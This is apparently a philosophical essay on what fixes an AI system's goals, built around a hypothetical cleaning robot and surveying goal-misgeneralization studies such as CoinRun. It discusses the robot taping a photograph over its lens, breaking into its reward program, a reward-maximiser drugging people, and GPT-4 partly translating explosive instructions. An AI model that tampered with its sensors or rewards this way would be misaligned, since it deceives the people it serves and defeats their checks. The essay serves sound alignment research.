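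Shea rejects the alternative view that a function is whatever would benefit the system in future, because almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances, and because a future benefit can't explain why a system does something now. Ramana, one of the speakers in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, has a different objection to defining functions by history. A heart that formed by chance would still pump, and Ramana thinks that denying it a function misses the reason for caring about functions.

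In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two senses in which something can be optimized, and thinks one can simply choose between them. Something is historically optimized if some process actually optimized it, and structurally optimized if we can predict a lot about it by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimized, so someone who adopts that sense can say they have meaning. That person must accept that if gas particles happened to spell out "1+1=2" for an instant, that would mean something too. Someone who finds this worse than denying that Swampman's thoughts have meaning can require a history, and add that Swampman's brain would soon start adjusting its thoughts to its surroundings. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that choosing structure means giving up teleosemantics, since history no longer determines content.

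Choosing structure doesn't help much with the robot, because we still predict G's activity slightly better by assuming that it reflects "clean" readings rather than clean floors.

### Chance, copying and imitation

Demski also mentions Papineau's reply that teleosemantics, like the theory that water is H₂O, is about the actual world and doesn't have to cover everything we can imagine. Demski adds that a case that depends on a miracle doesn't seem important for AI safety.

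A very small network, though, could match a trained one by chance without a miracle. A network with 20 weights that can each take only two values has about a million possible settings, and a computer choosing settings at random would soon hit on the trained network's exact weights. The resulting network would have a history of selection if an engineer tried many settings and kept the one that worked, but not if the engineer installed the weights without testing them. On a historical theory, then, two identical networks could differ in what they represent because only one engineer tested the weights. Large networks have far too many weights for a chance match, but the example suggests that the problem for historical theories doesn't depend on a miracle.

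Copying is easier for a historical theory to handle. If the company copies the robot's weights into another machine, the copy has those weights because training favoured them in the original, so it can inherit the original's functions. Freezing the weights doesn't remove functions either, and Butlin still counts a frozen robot as an agent. Butlin also considers an alternative view, that agents are systems with the capacity to learn in the right way. On that view, an untrained robot would be an agent, but it would stop being one if its weights were frozen. On Butlin's own approach, the robot becomes an agent gradually as it learns.

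Imitation is a harder case. Suppose the company records what the trained robot does in each situation and uses supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin holds that this mimic isn't an agent, even if it matches the original perfectly. The original learned to fetch the mop because fetching it led to later rewards, whereas the mimic learned to fetch it because "fetch the mop" was the correct answer in the recordings, and its training took no account of what happened next. Later rewards help to explain the mimic's behaviour, as Butlin recognizes, but only because they helped to produce the recordings.

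The mimic's parts can still have functions, since supervised learning also keeps what works. But it kept the mimic's parts because they helped match the recordings, so the mimic's evaluator may not have the function that G has. If the mimic happened to end up with the same weights as the original, the two would make the same plans in every room, although on Butlin's account only one would have a goal. Butlin could reply that the account was never meant to tell the two apart by their future behaviour.

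### Training on a new reward

Engineers often train a finished network further, which is called fine-tuning and adds to its training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that fine-tuning can give a language model's inner states functions that involve the world. If engineers fine-tune a chatbot for factual accuracy, its success depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the states that help it produce true answers then persist because they carry information that matters to that success.

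Suppose the company tries something similar with the robot. For another 500 episodes, an inspector looks under the furniture, and the robot gets a reward only if the whole floor is clean. If hidden dirt is as common as before, the inspector will find dirt that the camera missed in about five episodes. The robot can't see this dirt, so the five missing rewards may hardly change its weights. But reward now depends on the floor itself, as it would for a robot trained in simulation, so on Millikan's theory G would be about floors.

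A historical theory may therefore imply that G's content has changed, and that the robot has started making mistakes about hidden dirt, although it behaves just as it did before. The number of episodes this would take is also unclear. Shea counts very recent learning towards a function but says that stabilization comes in degrees, so for a time G may partly qualify for both functions.

The selection history might continue after training. If the company keeps producing this version of the robot because customers get clean floors, then clean floors help explain why these weights are still in use. That looks like selection for clean floors, with customers in the role of the training algorithm.

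### Deployment functions

The philosopher Iwan Williams thinks theories of AI representation shouldn't rely on training history at all. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), he proposes "deployment functions" instead. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word.

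Content belongs to a system's parts, though, and it is harder to see how intentions could give those parts their functions. Williams reports Hurshman's argument, in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. A watchmaker knows what each gear is for, but nobody at the cleaning company put G into the network, and perhaps nobody knows it is there.

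Williams answers that a part can get its function from its contribution to the whole. Ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this. Williams argues that forming the plates was still a function of the minerals, because that was how they contributed to the Romans' purpose for the concrete. Similarly, G's function is to do whatever it does that contributes to clean floors.

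Hurshman could reply that the minerals had a useful effect but no function. Williams needs more than a useful effect, because a part with a function can malfunction. If a part's function is merely the role it plays in some capacity of the whole, a part that stops playing that role has only changed function. Williams gets a standard for malfunction from the whole system. The concrete is supposed to last in seawater, so minerals that don't form plates are malfunctioning. This standard also allows for misrepresentation, since a part that should carry information about something may fail to.

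Even if Williams is right about the minerals, it isn't clear how to describe what G contributes. G might help to get floors clean by indicating clean floors, or by indicating "clean" readings, which usually come from clean floors. If the camera misses dirt under the sofa, G misrepresents the floor on the first description, but on the second G works properly and the camera is at fault. The company's intention determines what the robot is for, but not which description of G is correct, so the distance problem comes back for the robot's parts.

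Williams's definition also covers both designers and users. The letting agent's robot therefore has two functions, getting floors clean and making them look clean, and it can fail at one while succeeding at the other. This isn't necessarily a fault in the theory, since a chair can be for both sitting and standing on. But it means that "the robot's deployment function" may not refer to a single goal.

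### What interpretability researchers look for

Williams prefers deployment functions to historical ones mainly because they suit interpretability research, which studies the insides of neural networks. Researchers in this field want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and make models more useful. According to Williams, they typically want to explain how a part contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, and this contribution may differ from the role that training favoured.

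Researchers can study a network without knowing how its engineers trained it, but that doesn't show that they are looking for deployment functions. Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a description of a component's functional role can give the cause of its activation, what happens after it is active, or preferably both. Someone could learn these things about G without knowing what the robot was for.

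Researchers may also be interested in parts that contribute nothing to the intended task. Suppose the robot's network contains a part that detects opportunities to cover the lens. It doesn't help the robot clean floors, so it has no deployment function related to cleaning, and on Williams's account it would be hard to say that it represents anything. But a researcher worried about tampering would want to know what it detects.

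### The makers' goal and the robot's own

If the company's intention sets the standard, then a robot that tapes a photograph over its lens is malfunctioning, like a watch that runs slow. A customer could reasonably say so when asking for a refund. But this standard may describe only the goal the company gave the robot, not the robot's own goal. Similarly, a family may buy a dog to guard the house, but whether a burglar can distract it with food depends on what the dog wants.

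The objection that an artifact has only the goals people give it is plausible for a watch, which contains nothing else that could be a goal. But the robot has an evaluator that scores its plans, including plans nobody at the company has thought of, and the scores don't depend on what the company wanted.

Selling the robot to the letting agent changes its deployment function but not what it will do in the next room. Two robots with the same weights will also do the same things in the same circumstances, however they got those weights. So someone who fully understood how the network worked could not predict its behaviour any better by learning its history or what the company intended. Nobody understands large networks that well, and in practice history is usually better evidence than intention. Someone who knew what had earned reward would expect the robot to stop at a "clean" reading, as it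 did in the 100 episodes with hidden dirt, while someone who knew only that the company wanted clean floors would expect it to clean up the dirt under the sofa. The company's intention is a better guide to what the company will do, such as recalling the robot.

Training history is less informative about what the robot would do with a photograph, because it never had one. How the robot corrects itself might help more. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests that an artifact's mechanisms for compensating for disturbances can define what counts as an error, even if nobody explicitly intended it, because they work to keep the artifact connected to the same thing. Suppose the robot can predict how a sticker on its lens will change its readings. If it peels off a sticker that makes every floor look clean, it gives up easy "clean" readings to keep track of the floor.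 It is probably protecting its readings if it peels off only the stickers that make clean floors look dirty.

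## Interpretation and the possibility of no single answer

Someone who works out the robot's goal from the stickers it peels off is using behaviour as evidence. Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has a goal if crediting it with that goal, along with suitable beliefs, is the best way to explain and predict what it does. It doesn't matter how the goal got there or what anyone built the system for. According to Lederman and Mahowald (*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, 2024), the goal doesn't even need to correspond to anything in particular inside the system, as long as the overall pattern of behaviour is right.

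### The intentional stance and radical interpretation

One can predict a chess computer's next move by calculating it from physics, reading it off the program, or assuming that the computer wants to win and working out the best move. Daniel Dennett calls the last of these the intentional stance. The interpreter treats the system as rational, asks what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and expects it to act accordingly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description is useful for predicting what bears will do as the climate changes.

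In 1974, David Lewis set a similar task, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. A good interpretation must give Karl reasons for what he does, and beliefs and desires that he ought to have, given his evidence and upbringing. Lewis's other conditions concern Karl's language, so they don't apply to a robot that doesn't speak.

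In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that Dennett and Donald Davidson interpret people from behaviour alone, whereas Lewis also allows facts about the brain. Lewis didn't think anyone could carry out his task in practice, because nobody knows enough about Karl. But engineers know nearly everything about what an AI system computes, and Chalmers suggests building a "thought logging" program that would list the system's beliefs and goals. For a chess program, one entry might be "Goal: I win this game of chess." For the cleaning robot, somebody would have to decide between "Goal: the floor is clean" and "Goal: the camera reads 'clean'."

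### Two interpretations of one training record

As with Whyte's principle, either goal fits what the robot did if we pair it with a suitable belief. To fit the whole training record, a robot that wants a clean floor must believe that a "clean" reading shows the whole floor is clean, and a robot that wants a "clean" reading must believe that mopping is the only way to get one.

| Situation | Wants a clean floor | Wants a "clean" reading |
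|---|---|---|
| Training, visible dirt | Mops | Mops |
| Training, hidden dirt | Stops, wrongly believing that the floor is clean | Stops, having got what it wants |
| Training, clean floor | Stops | Stops |
| Later learns of dirt under the sofa | Tries to reach it | Leaves it |
| Later learns what a photograph does to the camera | Leaves the lens alone | Tapes the photograph over the lens |

Dennett's and Lewis's conditions don't favour either interpretation. Both interpretations give the robot reasons for what it did, and both attribute reasonable beliefs to it, since it had never seen hidden dirt or a photograph. The remaining question is what a robot ought to want. An animal needs food and safety, but the robot has no obvious needs apart from what the company built it for or what training rewarded, and those conflict.

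Bellot and colleagues prove a related result about beliefs. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and its training data fit two different models of how the treatments work. Engineers then deploy it to patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Their definitions of the two models imply these success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
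| In training, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| With blood pressure fixed, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| With blood pressure fixed, on the other | 80% | 40% |

Someone who had watched the system choose B throughout training couldn't tell whether it would now switch to A. The paper shows more generally that an agent's behaviour in training only sometimes rules out a choice after conditions change, and is more likely to do so if the later conditions were common in training. Both versions of the medical system have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs. The robot's goal is also in doubt, so its behaviour should be at least as hard to predict.

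These examples show that an observer may not know the goal, but there could still be a fact about what it is. Interpretationists can count what a system would do as well as what it has done, and a network with frozen weights already has a definite response to every possible image. The more serious possibility is that those responses fit neither goal. For example, the robot might use the photograph in bright rooms and mop in dim ones.

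### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well somebody's formal model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a behavioural definition, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores highly. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is just wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a later method might handle such cases by first estimating the agent's capabilities.

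Two other objections are harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or a full stomach, and no general method can distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition. The definition also assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, one might walk away from it as a bluff, and the calculations needed to interpret their behavior grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

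Other researchers look for goals inside the system by training a classifier on its internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems could implement the same goal in very different ways. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. This second objection assumes that the mouse's goal is cheese, but theories of content disagree about claims of that kind.

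They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points into groups and the classifiers received raw weights instead of the networks' activity.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with a language model's internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked the model to move through a grid to a target square, and decoded a rough map of its position and the target's from its activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the decoded map. This suggests that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than the lack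 of a goal. However, changing the activity in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the map guides them. The model also received the grid as text, so the decoding can't show whether the map is about the grid or the text.

Even a good map leaves some behaviour open to interpretation. In one version of the grid, the model picked up a useless key in 17 percent of its attempts. A desire for keys could explain this, and so could a belief that the key would help.

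Rajcic and Søgaard recommend giving up the search for inner goals and instead "rolling the tape", which means watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with several agents. This would be a sensible way to test the cleaning robot, but only if somebody thought to put a photograph in the simulation. They would most likely think of it because they suspected that the robot's goal is the reading.

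### Bergman on living with indeterminacy

Philosophers usually object to a theory of content if it fails to give a state a single content. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy, because vague words are indeterminate too and still work. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but the range of possible meanings is limited, and a man with a full head of hair is not bald on any of them. Similarly, teleosemantics may not determine whether a frog's signal means a dark speck, a fly or food, but it does rule out distant helicopters. Bergman contrasts this with a problem that Saul Kripke raised, in which a word's past uses fit any rule for its future use. That kind of indeterminacy would leave the word with no meaning.

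Bergman also argues that no single content is the right one for a theory to give the frog's signal, since this best explains why philosophers can't agree on one. This argument isn't very convincing, because philosophers disagree just as persistently about questions that presumably do have answers. He proposes instead that the signal has all of the contents in the range.

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) gives up the analogy with vagueness, concluding that vagueness "cannot carry this weight". The acceptable cut-off points for "tall" have no sharp boundary, but a theory that lists the contents of the frog's signal sharply separates what is on the list from what isn't. Leaving the list unsettled doesn't help, because if the signal met the conditions for having "speck" and "fly" as its contents, and also those for having "fly" and "food", it would have all three.

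The range of possible contents may also be wider. "An insect before a certain date or a pellet after it" fits every past success, so a defender has to exclude such contents as unnatural. The simplest version of the theory also allows the content to be the image on the frog's retina, which hardly anyone accepts.

Bergman still thinks that a state can have several contents. Each sets a standard that the state can meet or miss, and together they describe the state better than any one of them does. This view fits the robot's evaluator, G, quite well when G responds to the camera. In the 100 episodes with hidden dirt, G was right about the reading and wrong about the floor, and that may be a complete description of the case.

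It works less well for goals, which Bergman doesn't discuss. A frog can aim at both a speck and a fly with one flick of its tongue, but a robot with a photograph available must either clean the floor or leave it dirty. We can't predict which it will do by saying that it has both goals.

In *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic examines several current theories of content and concludes that none explains what gives representations their contents. Papic finds this perplexing because, in practice, people have no doubt that their own thoughts have definite meanings. Bergman answers that human beliefs are determinate because they draw on many kinds of evidence and serve many purposes. The robot has one camera and does little besides mop, so in this respect it is more like the frog.

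### Contents with no human equivalent

The robot's goal might also be definite but hard to put into words. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have contents that no human shares. They imagine a community where people have started to die younger. An AI system searches the data and finds a crucial factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, but doesn't match any human concept. A map-making system might even develop maps that people couldn't read as maps.

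This would make it harder to give an AI system instructions. A system without a concept of harm can't follow a rule against harming people. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one of the system's own concepts that is suitably related to human flourishing, or learning the new concept from the system.

A follower of Davidson might object that interpreters can always find some translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that humans may have no category that sorts things as the system does. But their first example may show only that humans lack a word. Doctors can learn to recognize a new disease before it has a name, and engineers could describe the robot's goal at length if it were an odd pattern of light and shade.

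The stranger cases raise the question of why we should call these states contents at all. Cappelen and Dever discuss someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because that is what its quartz crystals mean. They answer that genuine contents must play something like the role that contents play for people, such as helping to explain actions. But the better a content plays that role, the more we can describe it in human terms. They also describe actual AI systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien", partly because people build them to make familiar distinctions. So alien content is possible, but no one has found any. Still, an engineer who tests only whether the robot wants a clean floor or a "clean" reading could miss a third goal.

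### What an indeterminate goal would mean in practice

Suppose the company makes two copies of the trained robot and lets both keep learning. One gets an arm that can move furniture, and an inspector rewards it only when the whole floor is clean. The other works in a house full of photographs of clean floors, and the camera still determines its reward. A year later, the first robot moves the sofa to clean under it, while the second tapes photographs over the camera lens.

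Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks when it has just heard an air gun. He thinks the frog's signal probably meant flies from the start, though he mentions Schulte's suggestion that learning changed its content. It is harder to say that each of the two robots wanted all along what it wants now, because they began with the same weights and the same past. If one wanted clean floors from the start, the other presumably did too, and learning must then have changed what at least one of them wanted. If nothing in the original robot favoured the floor over the reading, learning gave both copies a definite goal that neither had before.

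If so, the company can't find out which of the two the original robot wants, however carefully it looks. A report that the robot wants clean floors would be premature, and further training could make it true or false. The company would do better to choose that training deliberately than to let customers' homes determine the goal.

The company may not need to know what the goal is about, because its customers care about whether the robot covers its lens. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside language models are too fragile, and that interpretability research should start from behaviour. Ruling out one dangerous action can also be easier than identifying a goal. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out such an action without knowing which model of the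 world the agent uses.

But behaviour in training rules out fewer possibilities when the new conditions were rare there, and the robot never had a photograph in training. Some actions, such as breaking into the reward program, are also too harmful for the company to wait and see whether they happen. The company then needs a prediction, which a claim about the robot's goal can provide.

Some theories' claims about content would not help the company. On Millikan's theory, robots with identical weights can have states with different contents, even though they would treat a photograph in the same way. For safety, the company needs to know what in the present network determines how the robot acts when the reading no longer matches the floor. Learning that G represents clean floors is useful only if a robot with such a state is more likely to leave the photograph alone.

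## Goal misgeneralization as a mistake or as a different goal

If reward always accompanies two outcomes, training alone doesn't settle which of them an agent will pursue when it can have only one. Researchers have studied this by training agents on tasks where the intended outcome and another outcome coincide, and then separating the two.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play it. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a route, but in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

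The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on its behavior, though. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained agent missed it less often.

They also trained a series of agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Moving it in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. Small variations helped less in a related experiment, where an agent had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always placed in a region near the upper right corner, and the agent still used the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large.

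### Whose standard the agent fails

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions gets little reward because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about has instead lost a capability. To make this distinction precise, they compare the hypothesis that a path comes from an agent pursuing some goal with the hypothesis that it comes from a device following fixed rules about what is in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The probability that a goal-pursuing agent produced the path was above 99.9 percent for paths that led to the goal's old location, but about 7 percent for mostly random paths.

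*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as the competent pursuit of an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. The system must be able to achieve the intended goal, and its behavior must be consistent with some other goal. It doesn't need an inner state that represents either goal. In one example, an agent has to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and it trains alongside a partner that knows the order. It learns to follow the partner. When the researchers substitute a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows that partner too, even though it can observe that its reward is negative.

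Both definitions rely on a standard from outside the agent. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. This is misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things.

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum post, objects that the term suggests the agent has misapplied one of its own concepts. Primates that grew smarter and invented condoms didn't misapply a concept of genetic fitness, since they had never been guided by one. Steve Byrnes replies in the comments that "mis-" refers to the programmer's standard, as when someone says their software did the wrong thing. Byrnes's reading seems to fit both definitions better. On that reading, calling CoinRun a case of goal misgeneralization leaves open whether the agent made a mistake.

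### Three descriptions of the agent

There are at least three ways to describe the agent that runs past the coin:

- It wants the coin and wrongly takes it to be at the end of the level.
- It wants to reach the end of the level and makes no mistake.
- Its goal never distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

The choice of interpretation affects what would correct the agent's behaviour. An agent that is wrong about the coin's location should change course when it learns where the coin is, without any change to its weights. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level will use any extra information to get there faster. If the agent's goal never distinguished the coin from the end of the level, there was no fact about which it wanted, and its behaviour in the new levels may depend on details of the network that nobody has thought about.

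"The end of the level" is also only a rough description of the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by building levels where it could pass through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it seems more accurate to say that the agent was trying to go right.

### What the theories of content imply

On a theory of selected effects, the agent's goal depends on why training kept the network's current weights. The game rewarded the agent for touching the coin and would not have rewarded it for reaching a wall with no coin beside it. By Millikan's reasoning, the coin explains the agent's success, and the end of the level mattered only because the coin was there. The agent's concept would be about the coin, and the agent would fail to achieve its goal whenever it ran past one.

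However, an agent with an unfulfilled goal is mistaken only if it also represents the coin as being at the end. The network had no memory and chose each move from a single image, so it couldn't have remembered seeing a coin there. Any belief about the coin's usual place would have to be built into its weights, where it might be hard to distinguish from a tendency to go right.

Papineau's version, which focuses on the most immediate effect a desire should produce, could give a different answer. If the agent reached the end and found no coin, the fault would seem to lie with the level, not the agent's goal. So the goal may have been to reach the end, in which case the agent succeeded. But one could also say that its job was to touch the coin, since the coin was within reach in the new levels. The theory needs a criterion for which parts of the training levels the agent could take for granted.

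An informational theory gives less basis for deciding whether the goal was about the coin or the end of the level. The two went together in every training level, so a state that was active at one carried the same information about the other. As with Dretske's magnetic bacteria, the training history doesn't favour either as the content. If the theory uses only the training levels, it supports the view that the goal never distinguished the two.

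The new levels help distinguish between the coin and the end of the level as the goal, at least for one part of the system. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing it a coin made no discernible difference. If a state is about what it responds to, those estimates were about the end of the level. But the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, while the part that chose the moves kept the agent going through it, so the critic's estimates may be about something other than the agent's goal.

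An interpretationist who says that the agent wanted the coin would also have to say that it kept believing the coin was at the end while a coin was in plain view. That fails Lewis's condition that beliefs should fit the evidence. It is simpler to say that the agent wanted to reach the end. But the agent occasionally got the coin, so it might also have had a weak preference for coins.

### What would show that the agent was mistaken

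The natural test is to let the agent find out where the coin is. The table shows what to expect from an agent that has frozen weights and can act on what it finds.

| What happens | Wants the coin but is wrong about its place | Wants to go as far right as possible |
|---|---|---|
| It recognizes a coin near its path | Changes course to get it | Keeps going right |
| It reaches the end and finds no coin | Goes back to look | Has no reason to go back |
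| It can pass through the wall where the coin usually is | Stops to look for the coin | Runs through the wall |

The CoinRun agent's behaviour mostly fits the right-hand column, but this is good evidence against a mistaken belief only if the agent recognized the coin. In training, a coin was always beside a wall, and the network may never have learned to pick out a coin in other surroundings. If the agent didn't recognize the coin, the fact that it ran past is little evidence about whether it wanted it. Agents that trained with some moved coins did learn to go after them, so networks of this type can learn to recognize coins, but this one may not have. A more direct check would be to look inside the network for information about the coin's position.

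Whether the agent goes back to look for the coin is also an unfair test, because this agent has no memory. It can't tell that it has already searched the end of the level, so it might fail to go back even if it wanted the coin.

The idea of a mistake is clearer in agents that keep their estimates separate from their targets, because researchers can point to the part of the system that was wrong. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets and use an estimator to judge whether they can reach them. A false estimate can lead such an agent to favour a problematic target, and better estimates reduce goal misgeneralization because the agent can reject more of these targets. But false estimates explain only some failures, since an agent could correctly estimate that it can reach the end of the level and still go there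 instead of to the coin.

### Whether the agent would act the same if the outcome were guaranteed

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for intention that doesn't require looking inside the agent. On their simplest definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if, were that outcome guaranteed either way, another action would be just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

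People often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these benefits would be enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if all of them were guaranteed. Each outcome in that set counts as intended.

This definition depends on what the agent believes and values. For cases where nobody knows these, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

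The paper applies the behavioural version to two kinds of CoinRun agent. The first was trained with the coin always at the end of the level. It keeps heading for the end even when there is a coin in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The second was trained with coins in many places. In the same situation, it goes to the coin instead of heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

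The verdicts are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Langosco and colleagues put coins in random places, so a coin was available but the agent wasn't guaranteed to get it. A stricter test would give the agent the coin whatever it did. Ward and colleagues also say they couldn't check every set of outcomes, so strictly they established only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the agent to run to the end.

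A deeper problem is that the test works only if the observer and the agent understand the situation in the same way. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian turns out to be his uncle, but Louis didn't intend to kill him by running over this pedestrian. Similarly, if the CoinRun agent didn't recognize the moved coin, it would have kept running even if it wanted the coin, because as far as it could tell nothing had changed. The test therefore can't rule out a mistaken belief unless we already know that the agent recognized the coin.

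Ward and colleagues found a case where this matters. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that it had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made GPT-4 recognize what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm.

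For the cleaning robot, guaranteeing a clean floor would usually also guarantee a "clean" reading. Suppose the company tells the robot that a human cleaner is about to clean the floor, and the robot stays in its dock. It might have wanted either the clean floor or the reading. To separate the two goals, the company would have to guarantee the reading without a clean floor, perhaps by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Even then, a robot that stopped mopping might want the reading, or might want a clean floor and think it had one. To conclude that the robot wanted the reading, the company would need to know that it recognized the photograph as a photograph.

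### How definite goals are outside training

CoinRun involves one pair of goals, but Brown and Young (2026) studied many more in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and color in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on another object. Brown and Young offered each agent pairs of objects (276 pairs in all), including some with shapes and colors it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

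Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score(A) − score(B))</sup>)

where the left-hand side is the probability that the agent chooses A over B. If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73 percent of the time. If B in turn scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the others.

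This counts against the idea that an agent has no definite preference between outcomes that always coincided in training. An interpretationist who also considers what an agent would do in new mazes can often find an answer even if the training record doesn't contain one, but the answer is often not a single goal. An agent that learned to find red crosses may value crosses a lot and red things a little, so neither "it wants red crosses" nor "it wants crosses" fully describes its preferences. The CoinRun agent's slight tendency to get the coin could be a preference of the same kind.

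It is also hard to predict which feature will matter most. Shape tended to matter more than color to Brown and Young's agents, whereas the agent that had learned to find a yellow line usually preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Brown and Young's agents often continued to value features of their original target after training on a new one, so two agents whose latest training was identical could have different preferences. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks. This supports using history as evidence about goals, but not the claim that history gives a goal its content. Their results come from one type of network in simple mazes, with a single training run for each agent.

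Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1 percent of the levels. An agent that always runs to the end scores at least 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may stop with this agent. They prove that this can happen whenever the levels where the two goals require different behavior are rare enough, though not that it will. In CoinRun, having such levels make up 2 percent of training was already enough to make a large difference.

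Their alternative is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, meaning where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores coins would then face many levels with the coin somewhere else, and could fall short by as much as 1 instead of 0.01. They prove that an agent which keeps its worst regret close to the minimum can't have this problem in any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods produced less goal misgeneralization than ordinary training, but didn't always prevent it.

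This method wouldn't help the cleaning robot with hidden dirt. It assumes that the reward is right in the levels that separate the goals, but the robot gets full reward for a floor with dirt under the sofa, so its regret is zero. The method also doesn't reveal what an agent wanted before the extra training. If the CoinRun agent learns to go after moved coins, training may have corrected its belief about where coins are or given it a new goal, and its score would improve by the same amount either way.

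### Whether a goal of reward counts

An agent that understood the game and whose goal was reward would go to the coin wherever it was. This behavior isn't goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, because an agent that misgeneralizes does badly on the training reward. One of the CoinRun researchers makes the same point in a comment on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. If designers reward an AI system for making people happy, and it locks people up and gives them opiates, the reward may be at fault, since the system is doing well by that standard.

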